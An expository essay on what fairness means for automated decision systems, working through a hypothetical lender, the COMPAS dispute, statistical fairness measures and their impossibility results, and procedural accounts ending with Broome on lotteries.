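# What Fairness Means in AI: Distributive, Relational and Legal Readings and Why They Diverge

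## What fairness is asked to judge, and one lending example

Fairness in artificial intelligence concerns whether automated systems treat people as they should when banks, employers, courts and public agencies use them to make decisions about individuals. A bank may use such a system to estimate who will repay a loan, a hospital may use one to rank patients for extra care, and a court may use one to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Almost everyone involved agrees that these systems should be fair, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the system makes errors equally often for different groups, while others mean that it applies the same impartial procedure to every case. Some look at who receives the benefits, or at whether people can still relate to one another as equals. Lawyers ask whether the user of the system has complied with discrimination law.

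Much of the current literature grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, both claims were accurate, and scholars have argued ever since about which of them, if either, bears on fairness.

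### From data to a score, and from a score to a decision

A lender's decision depends on whether the applicant will repay, which nobody knows on the day of the application. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) makes clear that this is why such decisions rely on prediction.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps in general form. The data for each past borrower consist of a list of features, v (income, length of employment, earlier debts), and an outcome, y (whether that person repaid). A learning algorithm uses these pairs to find a function that predicts outcomes from features as accurately as possible. The lender then applies the function to a new applicant's features to get a predicted outcome. This is often a probability, p = P(Y = 1 | X),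 the chance that a person with features X will repay. Lenders commonly convert the probability into a score or a band.

To turn a predicted probability of repayment, p, into a loan decision, the lender needs a rule, such as "lend if p is above a certain level". The rule usually depends on more than the prediction. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) mentions the interest rate and the bank's business strategy. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender G and a default costs it L. Lending is profitable on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or when p is greater than L/(G + L). The cut-off is 0.75 if a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, and 0.5 if the two amounts are equal, so two lenders could buy the same score and refuse different people.

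The person who builds the model and the person who sets the cut-off often work in different departments or for different companies, so a complaint about the outcome can reach the wrong person.

### Four targets of complaint

An applicant who calls the lender unfair may be objecting to the prediction, because she thinks the score is wrong about her or wrong more often about people like her. Some philosophers think a prediction can be judged fair or unfair by itself. Hedden, for instance, argues that a score must carry the same evidential weight whatever group a person belongs to. Scantamburlo and colleagues disagree. They argue that a COMPAS score harms nobody until a judge acts on it, so "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the prediction and the decision together.

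An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on algorithmic fairness supports their view. In it, a tool wrongly flags more Black inmates than white inmates as high risk. This looks unfair to the Black inmates if the flag means prison, but not if it brings them helpful services, even though the scores are the same. The harm therefore depends on how the scores are used. Scantamburlo and colleagues still hold the modeller responsible for delivering a sound prediction and whatever the decision-maker needs to know to use it fairly.

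The complaint may instead concern the decision rule. Kuppler and colleagues place questions of distributive justice (who should get which benefits and burdens) here, and give the example of an employment agency that predicts who will still be out of work in six months. However accurate its predictions are, the agency must still decide whether to give its training places to, for example, the jobseekers in greatest hardship or those who have contributed most to public welfare in the past.

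A third possible target is the distribution of loans after the lender has processed the applications. A lender can apply a rule correctly and still give most of the credit to one part of a city. People disagree about whether a single firm is responsible for that outcome. The philosopher John Rawls, in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), wrote about the major institutions of a whole society and warned that principles suited to them might not suit private associations.

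Finally, someone may object to the social relations around the system. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes hiring software that makes candidates talk to a camera with no interviewer present, or play a game in which they decide when to pop a virtual balloon. Employers use such tools mostly to fill retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. Narayanan argues that the tools demean candidates even where they produce no disparity by race or sex. Checking the statistics of one system would not reveal this injury, because it lies in making only some groups of workers perform for a machine.

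### Bias, discrimination and justice

Bias is one of three related words often used in place of fairness. In statistics, it means systematic error, where an estimate is consistently too high or too low. Writers on AI use the word much more broadly. The 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses it for both unjust and merely inaccurate performance, and notes a looser use for almost any problem between the first framing of a task and deployment. The narrow sense is worth keeping because a score can be free of systematic error and still seem unfair when it accurately reflects a difference that people think the lender should not act on.

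In law, discrimination is wrongful disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or disability on which the law restricts differential treatment. If a lender carelessly loses an applicant's file, she may fairly complain, but she has no discrimination claim unless the loss was connected with such a trait. Narayanan makes the same point about COMPAS. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, people could still ask whether a state may lock someone up before trial for what that person might do.

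Justice is the broadest of the three. Its classic definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* takes from a sixth-century codification of Roman law, is the constant will "to render to each his due". Some writers use "fairness" for comparisons between people and "justice" for what each person is owed regardless of how others fare. The essay *Distributive Justice* instead distinguishes two kinds of fairness. Comparative fairness requires that everyone get the same proportion of what they are due, and full fairness requires that they get all of it. If a firm owes two people £100 each and pays each of them £50, it meets the standard of comparative fairness but not full fairness, because it still owes each of them £50. Writers on algorithms use "fairness" for both kinds of complaint, which is one reason their arguments can fail to address each other.

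### One concept, several conceptions

Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Rawls separated the concept of justice from conceptions of it to describe how people can share the word but disagree about what it requires. The concept, which rival views share, is that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception is a particular account of which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

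The same separation works for fairness. Two people can agree that the lender must draw no arbitrary distinctions but disagree about whether an applicant's postcode is arbitrary or counts as evidence. The separation shows that they are arguing about the same thing, though Rawls wrote that it "settles no important questions".

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, went further and claimed that some disputes about the proper use of a word never end, yet are genuine, with respectable arguments on each side. He asked his readers to imagine a championship in a game rather like skittles, with no points, no judges and no fixed season. The champions are the team that plays the game best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each has loyal supporters who believe their side plays the game as it should be played, and who try to win over the undecided. Keeping score would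 not settle the dispute, because the supporters disagree about what should earn points.

Gallie held that a concept is contested in this way only if it expresses approval of an achievement with several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity. New circumstances must also be able to change what counts as success in ways nobody can predict. People who use the concept must know that others contest their use, and have some grasp of the standards those others apply.

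Gallie added two further conditions to answer the objection that the lovers of speed and the lovers of direction may be playing different games, using one word for two concepts that never competed. All parties must trace their use of the word back to an exemplar, an original performance or tradition whose authority they all accept. It must also be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

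Gallie's own examples were art, democracy, social justice and membership of a religion. Others have since applied his term to fairness, including Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) in *This Thing Called Fairness*. Fairness easily meets most of his conditions, since it is a word of praise, it covers both treatment and results, and people rank those differently. The exemplar he also requires is harder to find. Nearly everyone accepts the maxim "treat like cases alike", but it can support either side in the COMPAS dispute, because "alike" can mean having the same score or behaving the same way afterwards. If a lawyer and a statistician share nothing more definite than that maxim, Gallie's imagined critic may be right about at least part of the quarrel.

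### Why people disagree: three explanations

The critic explains that people use the word "fairness" for different questions. Mulligan and colleagues, who work across law, computing and applied mathematics, compared how different disciplines use it. Lawyers ask whether a decision rested on a forbidden trait, and whether the person affected could see the evidence and challenge it. Philosophers connect fairness with moral duty, dignity and the division of goods. Social scientists study power and institutions, including how categories such as race come to exist. In mathematics and computing, fairness is usually a property defined for a particular task, such as cutting a cake so that nobody prefers another person's slice.

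Even the word "algorithm" has different meanings. To the computer scientist Donald Knuth, it is a finite series of precisely specified steps. To the communications scholar Christian Sandvig, it is the whole process by which people use a computer to do something, including the choices they make. "Is the algorithm fair?" can therefore be a question about the steps or about the whole process. Mulligan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness requires, not about how COMPAS performed. Gallie observed that in disputes over contested concepts, each party hears the other out and still insists that its own use is the proper one. This suggests that confusion over terms is not the only cause of the disagreement.

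That persistence suggests another explanation: people hold different values. Two observers may ask the same question about a lender's cut-off and accept the same figures, yet one thinks that anybody who would repay has earned a loan, while the other thinks that people with the least access to credit should come first. Starke, Blanke and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on the (Un)fairness of Artificial Intelligence*, link the many formal definitions of fairness to diverse perspectives and note that the definitions can conflict. Narayanan holds that nobody can decide on scientific grounds alone how strong a correction to apply, so the choice is political.

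Disputes about values can still be reasonable. Gallie described a wavering supporter who watches a rival team and sees in its play, more clearly than before, what he had always admired in the game. This gives him a reason to change sides, even though the same performance impresses his friends without winning them over.

People may also disagree about facts. COMPAS predicts whether a person will be arrested again, which it uses as a stand-in for crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate any difference in conduct. Lending records are incomplete too, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Two people with the same values may therefore disagree about a score because one trusts the records behind it and the other doesn't. Better data could settle that disagreement, but not one about who deserves credit.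 The explanations are compatible, and all three may apply to a dispute over a single lender.

### The lender

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a lender, and the two groups differ in ethnicity, which is a protected characteristic. The lender scores applicants into a high band and a low band, and lends only to the high band. In both groups, 80% of high-band applicants repay, and 20% of low-band applicants would repay if they got a loan. Group A has 600 people in the high band and 400 in the low band, while group B has 200 in the high band and 800 in the low band.

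| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band: receive a loan | 600 | 200 |
| of whom repay (true positives) | 480 | 160 |
| of whom default (false positives) | 120 | 40 |
| Low band: refused | 400 | 800 |
| of whom would have repaid (false negatives) | 80 | 160 |
| of whom would have defaulted (true negatives) | 320 | 640 |
| All who repay or would have repaid | 560 | 320 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the lender is trying to predict. Here that outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 560 in 1,000 for group A and 320 in 1,000 for group B. A "positive" is a prediction of repayment, which leads to a loan. A true positive is a borrower who repays, and a false positive is one who defaults. With COMPAS, a positive was a prediction of crime, so a false positive seriously harmed the defendant. With the lender, the clearest grievance belongs to the false negatives,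 the 80 people in group A and 160 in group B who would have repaid but were refused loans. Loans go to 480 of the 560 would-be repayers in group A and 160 of the 320 in group B.

An actual lender could fill in only the top half of the table. The figures for refused applicants are assumed, which removes one of the factual disputes that arise in real cases. Another remains open, because the counts don't explain why fewer members of group B would repay.

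The lender could have produced these counts without ever recording anyone's ethnicity. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without being one itself. Mulligan and colleagues give the example of credit decisions based on American ZIP codes, which can disadvantage an ethnic group whose members live close together. The lender's own score also carries such information. Of the 800 people in the high band, 600 belong to group A, and of the 1,200 in the low band, 800 belong to group B. Guessing "A" for everyone in the high band and "B" for everyone in the low band would be correct for 1,400 of the 2,000 applicants, compared with about 1,000 for random guessing.

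People who understand fairness as equal statistics first ask whether the lender's decisions are right, and wrong, equally often for groups A and B. Those who understand it as impartial procedure ask whether the lender applied the same rule to every applicant, used accurate and relevant information, and gave applicants a chance to contest the result. People concerned with just distribution first ask whether the lender, or the society around it, can justify a division of 600 loans for one group and 200 for the other. Defenders of equal standing ask whether the refusals help keep members of group B in an inferior position. Discrimination lawyers first ask whether the lender treated anyone worse because of ethnicity, or used a neutral-looking score that disadvantages group B without adequate justification.

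## Fairness as equal statistics across groups

An auditor can test a lender for equal statistics with only three facts about each applicant: the group, the decision and the outcome. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives this as one attraction of such criteria. The auditor compares the system's predictions with what happened and doesn't need to examine the software, which may be proprietary or too complex to read. A regulator can set a numerical limit in a rule and compare lenders by the same measure, and engineers can build the limit into a model as a constraint.

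The approach is older than machine learning. Specialists in school and job testing were already writing down rival definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, and they found that a single test could not satisfy them all (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026, *The Pokémon Theorem*).

### Four measures applied to the lender

Let G stand for an applicant's group and S for the score. Let D = 1 if the lender grants the loan, and Y = 1 if the applicant repays it or would have repaid it if granted. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that an applicant from group A gets a loan.

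Demographic parity holds when each group gets loans at the same rate, so that P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B). The lender approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B. This measure needs no repayment data, which helps if the repayment records are suspect. Hedden notes a common objection that a lender who predicted every repayment perfectly would fail the test whenever the groups' base rates differ. Here that lender would make 560 loans to group A and 320 to group B. The four-fifths rule in American employment law is a looser version of this measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as treating a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

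Equalised odds holds when P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G) and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G) are each the same across groups. The first is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of would-be repayers who get loans. It is 480/560, or 85.7%, in group A and 160/320, or 50%, in group B. The second is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of would-be defaulters who get loans. It is 120/440, or 27.3%, in group A and 40/680, or 5.9%, in group B. Would-be repayers and would-be defaulters both find it easier to borrow if they are in group A. Equalised odds is based on the idea that people who behave in the same way should fare the same, whichever group they belong to.

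Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) to be the same in each group for every score s. The lender meets this requirement because, in both groups, 80% of the high band and 20% of the low band repay or would repay if given a loan. A stricter version also requires the score to equal the observed frequency, so that, for example, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay.

Predictive parity concerns only the people who get loans. It holds when P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G), the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in each group. The lender meets this too, since 480/600 and 160/200 both equal 80%.

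| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 60% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 85.7% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 27.3% | 5.9% |
| Repayment in the high band | 80% | 80% |
| Repayment in the low band | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions overall | 80% | 80% |

A score with only two values that satisfies calibration also satisfies predictive parity. A score with more values can satisfy calibration but violate predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, and the approved members of group A mostly score 95% while those of group B mostly score 75%. Even if every score is accurate for both groups, the approved borrowers in group A will repay more often, which violates predictive parity.

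### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The lender's mixed results follow from arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN would-be repayers, of whom TPR × pN get loans, and (1 − p)N would-be defaulters, of whom FPR × (1 − p)N get loans. Among borrowers, the ratio of defaulters to repayers must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

[FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

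and, rearranged,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

This is Chouldechova's identity. It gives 1.27 × 0.25 × 0.857 = 0.273 for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059 for group B, as in the table.

The first factor depends only on the base rate, which the lender does not control. Suppose the lender also lent to 85.7% of would-be repayers in group B, while keeping the repayment rate among borrowers at 80%. Group B's false positive rate would then be 10.1%, still far below group A's 27.3%. When base rates differ, all three quantities can match only in extreme cases, such as when no borrower defaults.

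Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a similar reason. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and FPR, so their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The approval rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and the second condition means that applicants who would default are as likely to get a loan as applicants who would repay.

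The lender can still choose which measure to satisfy. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that equalises both error rates by making some decisions at random. In the running example, the lender could approve a random 66% of group A's high band (about 395 people). In group B it could approve the whole high band and a random 13% of the low band (about 103 more people). The true positive rate would then be about 56% in both groups and the false positive rate about 18%. The scores would still be calibrated, but only about 60% of group B's borrowers would repay, compared with 80% of group A's. About 164 people in group A who would have repaid would lose their loans, while about 21 people in group B who would repay would gain one. Defaults in group B would rise from 40 to about 122. *On the Societal Impact of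 Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group in the strict sense, the same average score in both groups for the positive class (here, would-be repayers), and the same average score in both groups for the negative class (would-be defaulters). A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

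To see why, let x be the average score of would-be repayers and y that of would-be defaulters, and suppose that both are the same in each group. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p(1 − x + y) = y. If this holds for two different values of p, then y must be 0 and x must be 1, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0. The actual lender's would-be repayers average only 0.71 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

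If the groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, equal to the shared base rate, but this would not help a lender choose borrowers. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, so a lender cannot avoid it by replacing the software with loan officers.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

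ProPublica's journalists examined defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored from 1 to 10, and counted every score above 4 as high risk. They found that the tool was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but that the kinds of mistake differed. Among people who did not reoffend, it labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who reoffended, it labelled Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants.

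Northpointe answered that these were the wrong measures. Among defendants whom COMPAS labelled high risk, about the same share of each group reoffended, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. Flores and colleagues showed that it was also well calibrated. Other critics thought ProPublica's cut-off score was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found a large imbalance in error rates at that cut-off too.

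Her data covered 6,150 defendants, of whom 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for the first group and 0.64 for the second. Even if COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, predictive parity would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. In fact, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which raises the ratio towards the twofold gap that ProPublica found.

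Arithmetic may explain the gap in false positive rates, but Chouldechova showed that the gap can still lead to longer penalties for Black defendants. She imagined a court that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties differ by 12 months and the false positive rates by 20 percentage points, Black defendants in this group serve an average of 2.4 months more than white defendants.

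### Fairness between individuals

All of these measures are averages, so a lender can satisfy them while treating individuals arbitrarily. It could reach demographic parity by approving group B's high band and then choosing another 400 applicants from the group at random. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed an alternative, individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly.

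In the formal version, a distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and a second distance, D, measures how differently the system M treats them. M may randomise, so it gives each person a probability of each result. The condition is that D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people. For example, if two loan applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

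Whether the lender satisfies individual fairness depends on d. Suppose d is the difference between two people's chances of repaying, and a high-band and a low-band applicant are 0.6 apart. If the lender always approves the high-band applicant and never the low-band one, their chances of approval differ by 1, which violates individual fairness. To comply while still approving the whole high band, the lender would have to approve at least 40% of the low band at random. If d instead ignored payments missed because of illness, a different set of applicants would count as similar, and the lender would have to treat them similarly. Corbett-Davies and Goel remark that Dwork and colleagues do not say how to measure similarity. The definition from Dwork and colleagues makes "treat like cases alike" precise, but someone still has to decide which cases are alike. A distance that places most of group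 B far from most of group A would permit a very large gap in approvals between the groups.

### What a gap in error rates measures

Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that error rates measure fairness, because they think the rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group. The lender illustrates their point. It treats applicants in the same band alike, but group B's true positive rate is lower because half of its would-be repayers are in the low band, compared with one in seven of group A's. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A lender that discriminates demands better odds of repayment from one group than from the other, so the evidence of discrimination is in how it treats applicants close to the cut-off, whereas error rates also count applicants far from it.

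They tested the idea on the Broward County data with their own model of rearrest for violent crime. The model predicted about equally well for both groups. It gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time for Black defendants and 75% for white ones. Yet its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They then blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high and low risks together. The false positive rates became equal only when the 76% had fallen to 57%, where 50% is pure guessing. At that point, the Black defendants whom the court would detain were no longer the riskiest, but were selected largely by chance.

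Keeping the scores intact and changing the cut-offs also has a drawback. If the best policy were to detain everyone with at least a 25% risk, equal false positive rates would require cut-offs of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then release some Black defendants who were riskier than white defendants it detained. If crime mostly harms people in the defendant's own community, both groups could be worse off.

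A group's false positive rate can improve when the group's treatment gets worse. In another of their examples, prosecutors start enforcing minor drug offences that disproportionately involve Black people, and judges release the new defendants as low risk. The court wrongly detains the same number of people, but the calculation now includes more people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate falls.

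These results show that a gap in error rates does not prove discrimination, but the gap may still matter. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single cut-off may be wrong if errors harm one group more, or if the records misstate the outcome. The 160 people in group B who were refused loans but would have repaid them also have a complaint that using a single cut-off doesn't resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a version of it from the philosopher Grant, who observes that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood therefore struggles to show that she is reliable, though the true positive rate at least takes refusals of such borrowers into account.

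Calibration has weaknesses too. Suppose that all of group B lives in one postcode and all of group A in another, and that the lender scores people by postcode alone, giving group B 0.32 and group A 0.56. Both scores are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender refuses everyone in group B, including the 32% who would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal American practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods.

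### Hedden's coins and the replies

Hedden went further than Corbett-Davies and Goel. He listed eleven statistical criteria and argued that all except calibration within groups are unnecessary for fairness. His example is an algorithm that seems obviously fair and cannot be improved, yet violates the other ten. People in two rooms each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that chance as its score, predicts heads when it is above one half, and ignores which room anyone is in.

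Suppose Room A has 5 coins with a 0.8 chance of heads and 15 with a 0.4 chance, and Room B has 10 coins with a 0.7 chance and 10 with a 0.3 chance (these numbers are illustrative, not Hedden's). The expected number of heads is 10 out of 20 in each room, so the base rates are equal.

| Expected result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 25% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 40% | 70% |
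| False positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong predictions overall | 35% | 30% |

The algorithm also violates the other five criteria Hedden considers. No one in either room seems to have grounds for complaint, so he concludes that violating these criteria does not make an algorithm unfair, though he allows that it may be some evidence of unfairness.

Some critics think coins are the wrong test. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives a fact about that coin, but a lender must infer an applicant's chances from what other people with similar records did. The applicant can object to being judged by other people's behaviour, an objection that doesn't apply to the coin's label.

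Deborah Hellman's position is closer to Hedden's than it first appears. In 2020, before Hedden's article came out, she argued that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but does not constitute it. She cares about the ratio because it may show that a decision-maker weighs the two errors differently for different people. The lender's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate is 1.9 for group A and 0.12 for group B. On her view, this difference needs an explanation, and the lender has one, since it used the same cut-off for both groups and the ratio also depends on base rates.

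Benjamin Eva accepts Hedden's focus on accuracy but proposes a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires a group's average score to mirror its base rate. The lender meets this criterion, with averages of 0.56 and 0.32. The redlining lender also meets it, because it gives everyone in a group that same average. Base rate tracking may be a reasonable minimum, but it does not protect the creditworthy members of group B.

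Others doubt that calibration deserves special status. In reply to Hedden's appeal to equal evidential weight, the philosopher Lily Hu argues that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them at once. In group B's low band, for instance, nurses might repay 40% of the time and everyone else less than 20%, so the same low score would mean different things for nurses and for the rest. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, adds that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration in a given case depends on how the quality of the scores affects each group's welfare.

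Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, tries to keep both equalised odds and predictive parity by applying them to matched groups. Matching, a method from causal inference, compares members of the two groups who are alike in other relevant respects. A simple version for the lender would match applicants by band, pairing all 200 high-band members of group B and 400 from its low band with the same number from each band of group A. Both matched groups would then have a true positive rate of 66.7%, a false positive rate of 11.1% and a positive predictive value of 80%, so both criteria would be met.

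Matching achieves this by removing the difference in base rates. It can show that the lender treats similar applicants similarly, but not why so few members of group B are in the high band. It also assumes that ethnicity can be separated from the features used for matching. Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann dispute this for race and sex, which they think are partly made up of such features.

### How much tolerance helps

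The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few regulators would demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed a gap between groups of, say, two, five or ten percentage points. Using formal analysis and five real datasets, they found many possible models that nearly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. Near-equality was often easier to achieve when there were fewer loans or places to give out.

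Suppose the base rates are 55% and 45%, the true positive rate is 70% in both groups, and the predictive values are 82.5% and 77.5%. Chouldechova's identity then gives false positive rates of 18.1% and 16.6%, so the groups differ by no more than five points on any of the three measures. With the lender's base rates of 56% and 32%, and the other values unchanged, the false positive rates are 18.9% and 9.6%. Allowing gaps of up to five points can therefore remove the conflict when base rates differ modestly, but the lender would also need better predictions.

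Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much accuracy helps. Their result covers scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. It adds together two weighted quantities: miscalibration, which is the difference in outcomes between groups at the same score, and imbalance, which is the difference in scores between people with the same outcome. In the lender's terms,

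miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)],

where MSE is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome. The authors call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. For the lender, the MSE is 0.16. Group A makes up 63.6% of would-be repayers and 39.3% of would-be defaulters, so the budget is about 0.039. Because the score is calibrated in both groups, all of this takes the form of imbalance. If the lender could sort people into bands that repay 90% and 10% of the time, the MSE would fall to 0.09 and the budget to 0.022.

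An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and one that reduces accuracy increases the total. In experiments on the COMPAS data, standard fairness methods tended to reduce one measure of unfairness while raising another. However, the total can be small even when two imbalances are large, because imbalances in opposite directions cancel out. The result also weakens when the outcome is not a simple yes or no. If a lender predicts how much of a loan someone will repay, calibration and balance can sometimes both hold even though the groups differ and the predictions are imperfect.

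Other researchers change the criteria or the setting. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration to a condition they call Spanning, which can coexist with equalised odds in non-trivial cases. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the decision rule. If applicants respond to the lender's policy, the base rate is no longer fixed, and a suitable rule can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity. How useful this is for lending depends on why people default, because a rule can encourage borrowers to take more care over payments but cannot stop them losing their jobs.

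Equalising the base rates in the data is a poor substitute for changing them in the world. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring records until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Matsui Smola and Smola are the most pessimistic about testing. They prove that if the features of two groups have different distributions, no finite list of tests can certify a system as fair, because a system that passes them all will still fail some other test, even if the base rates are equal. They treat any difference between the groups in the average of some function of the features as a possible violation. The two rooms of coins also fail by that standard, because their labels have different distributions.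 The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness, but someone who agrees with Hedden about the coins will not regard every failed test as an injustice.

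## Fairness as impartial procedure

Hedden's coin algorithm seems fair because it assesses every coin in the same way, by the one fact that matters. On the procedural reading, a decision about people is likewise fair when it comes from a consistent, unbiased and reasoned procedure, whatever the result. By this standard, the lender's approval rates of 60% and 20% are not unfair in themselves, although the gap is a good reason to check the procedure.

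### Like cases and the standard of likeness

The best-known rule of impartial procedure is "treat like cases alike". Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), pointed out that the idea of justice also includes a standard for deciding which cases are alike, and that this standard varies with the purpose. A lender that refuses everyone whose surname begins with M follows the rule if its standard for likeness is surname.

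The legal scholar Peter Westen criticised the rule on similar grounds in 1982. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, illustrate his point with a tall man and a short woman who are equally good at making widgets. The two are alike for the purposes of a widget factory, but not for those of a men's basketball team. Two loan applicants may likewise have the same chance of repaying but differ in how badly they need credit. Nobody can tell whether the lender treated them alike without deciding what the loans are for.

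In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a method that is sure to meet it. If the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice, she will cut equal slices. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a standard but no sure method. A criminal trial should convict only the guilty, yet even a careful court sometimes convicts an innocent person. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and a fair procedure makes its result fair. For example, whatever each gambler holds after a series of fair bets is fair.

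Lending is a case of imperfect procedural justice. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but by relying on its score it refuses 240 people who would have repaid. Following the procedure correctly excuses those refusals only if the lender had no better procedure reasonably available, and even then it does not make them right.

Suppose, however, that the lender has money for only 400 loans. All 800 people in the high band have the same 80% chance of repaying, and the lender knows nothing that distinguishes them. No particular set of 400 is the right one, so the lender could fairly draw lots.

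### Claims and lotteries

The philosopher John Broome explained in 1990 why a lottery is fair in such a case, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on his account. On this account, a person has a claim to a good when fairness itself requires that she get it, perhaps because of her need or merit. Fairness consists in satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

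Two patients have equal claims to a kidney that only one can receive. For a utilitarian, once the doctors have found the best use of the kidney, the patient who loses out has no further complaint. On Broome's view, that patient still has a claim, and simply overriding it is unfair. A lottery gives both patients an equal chance, which he called a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

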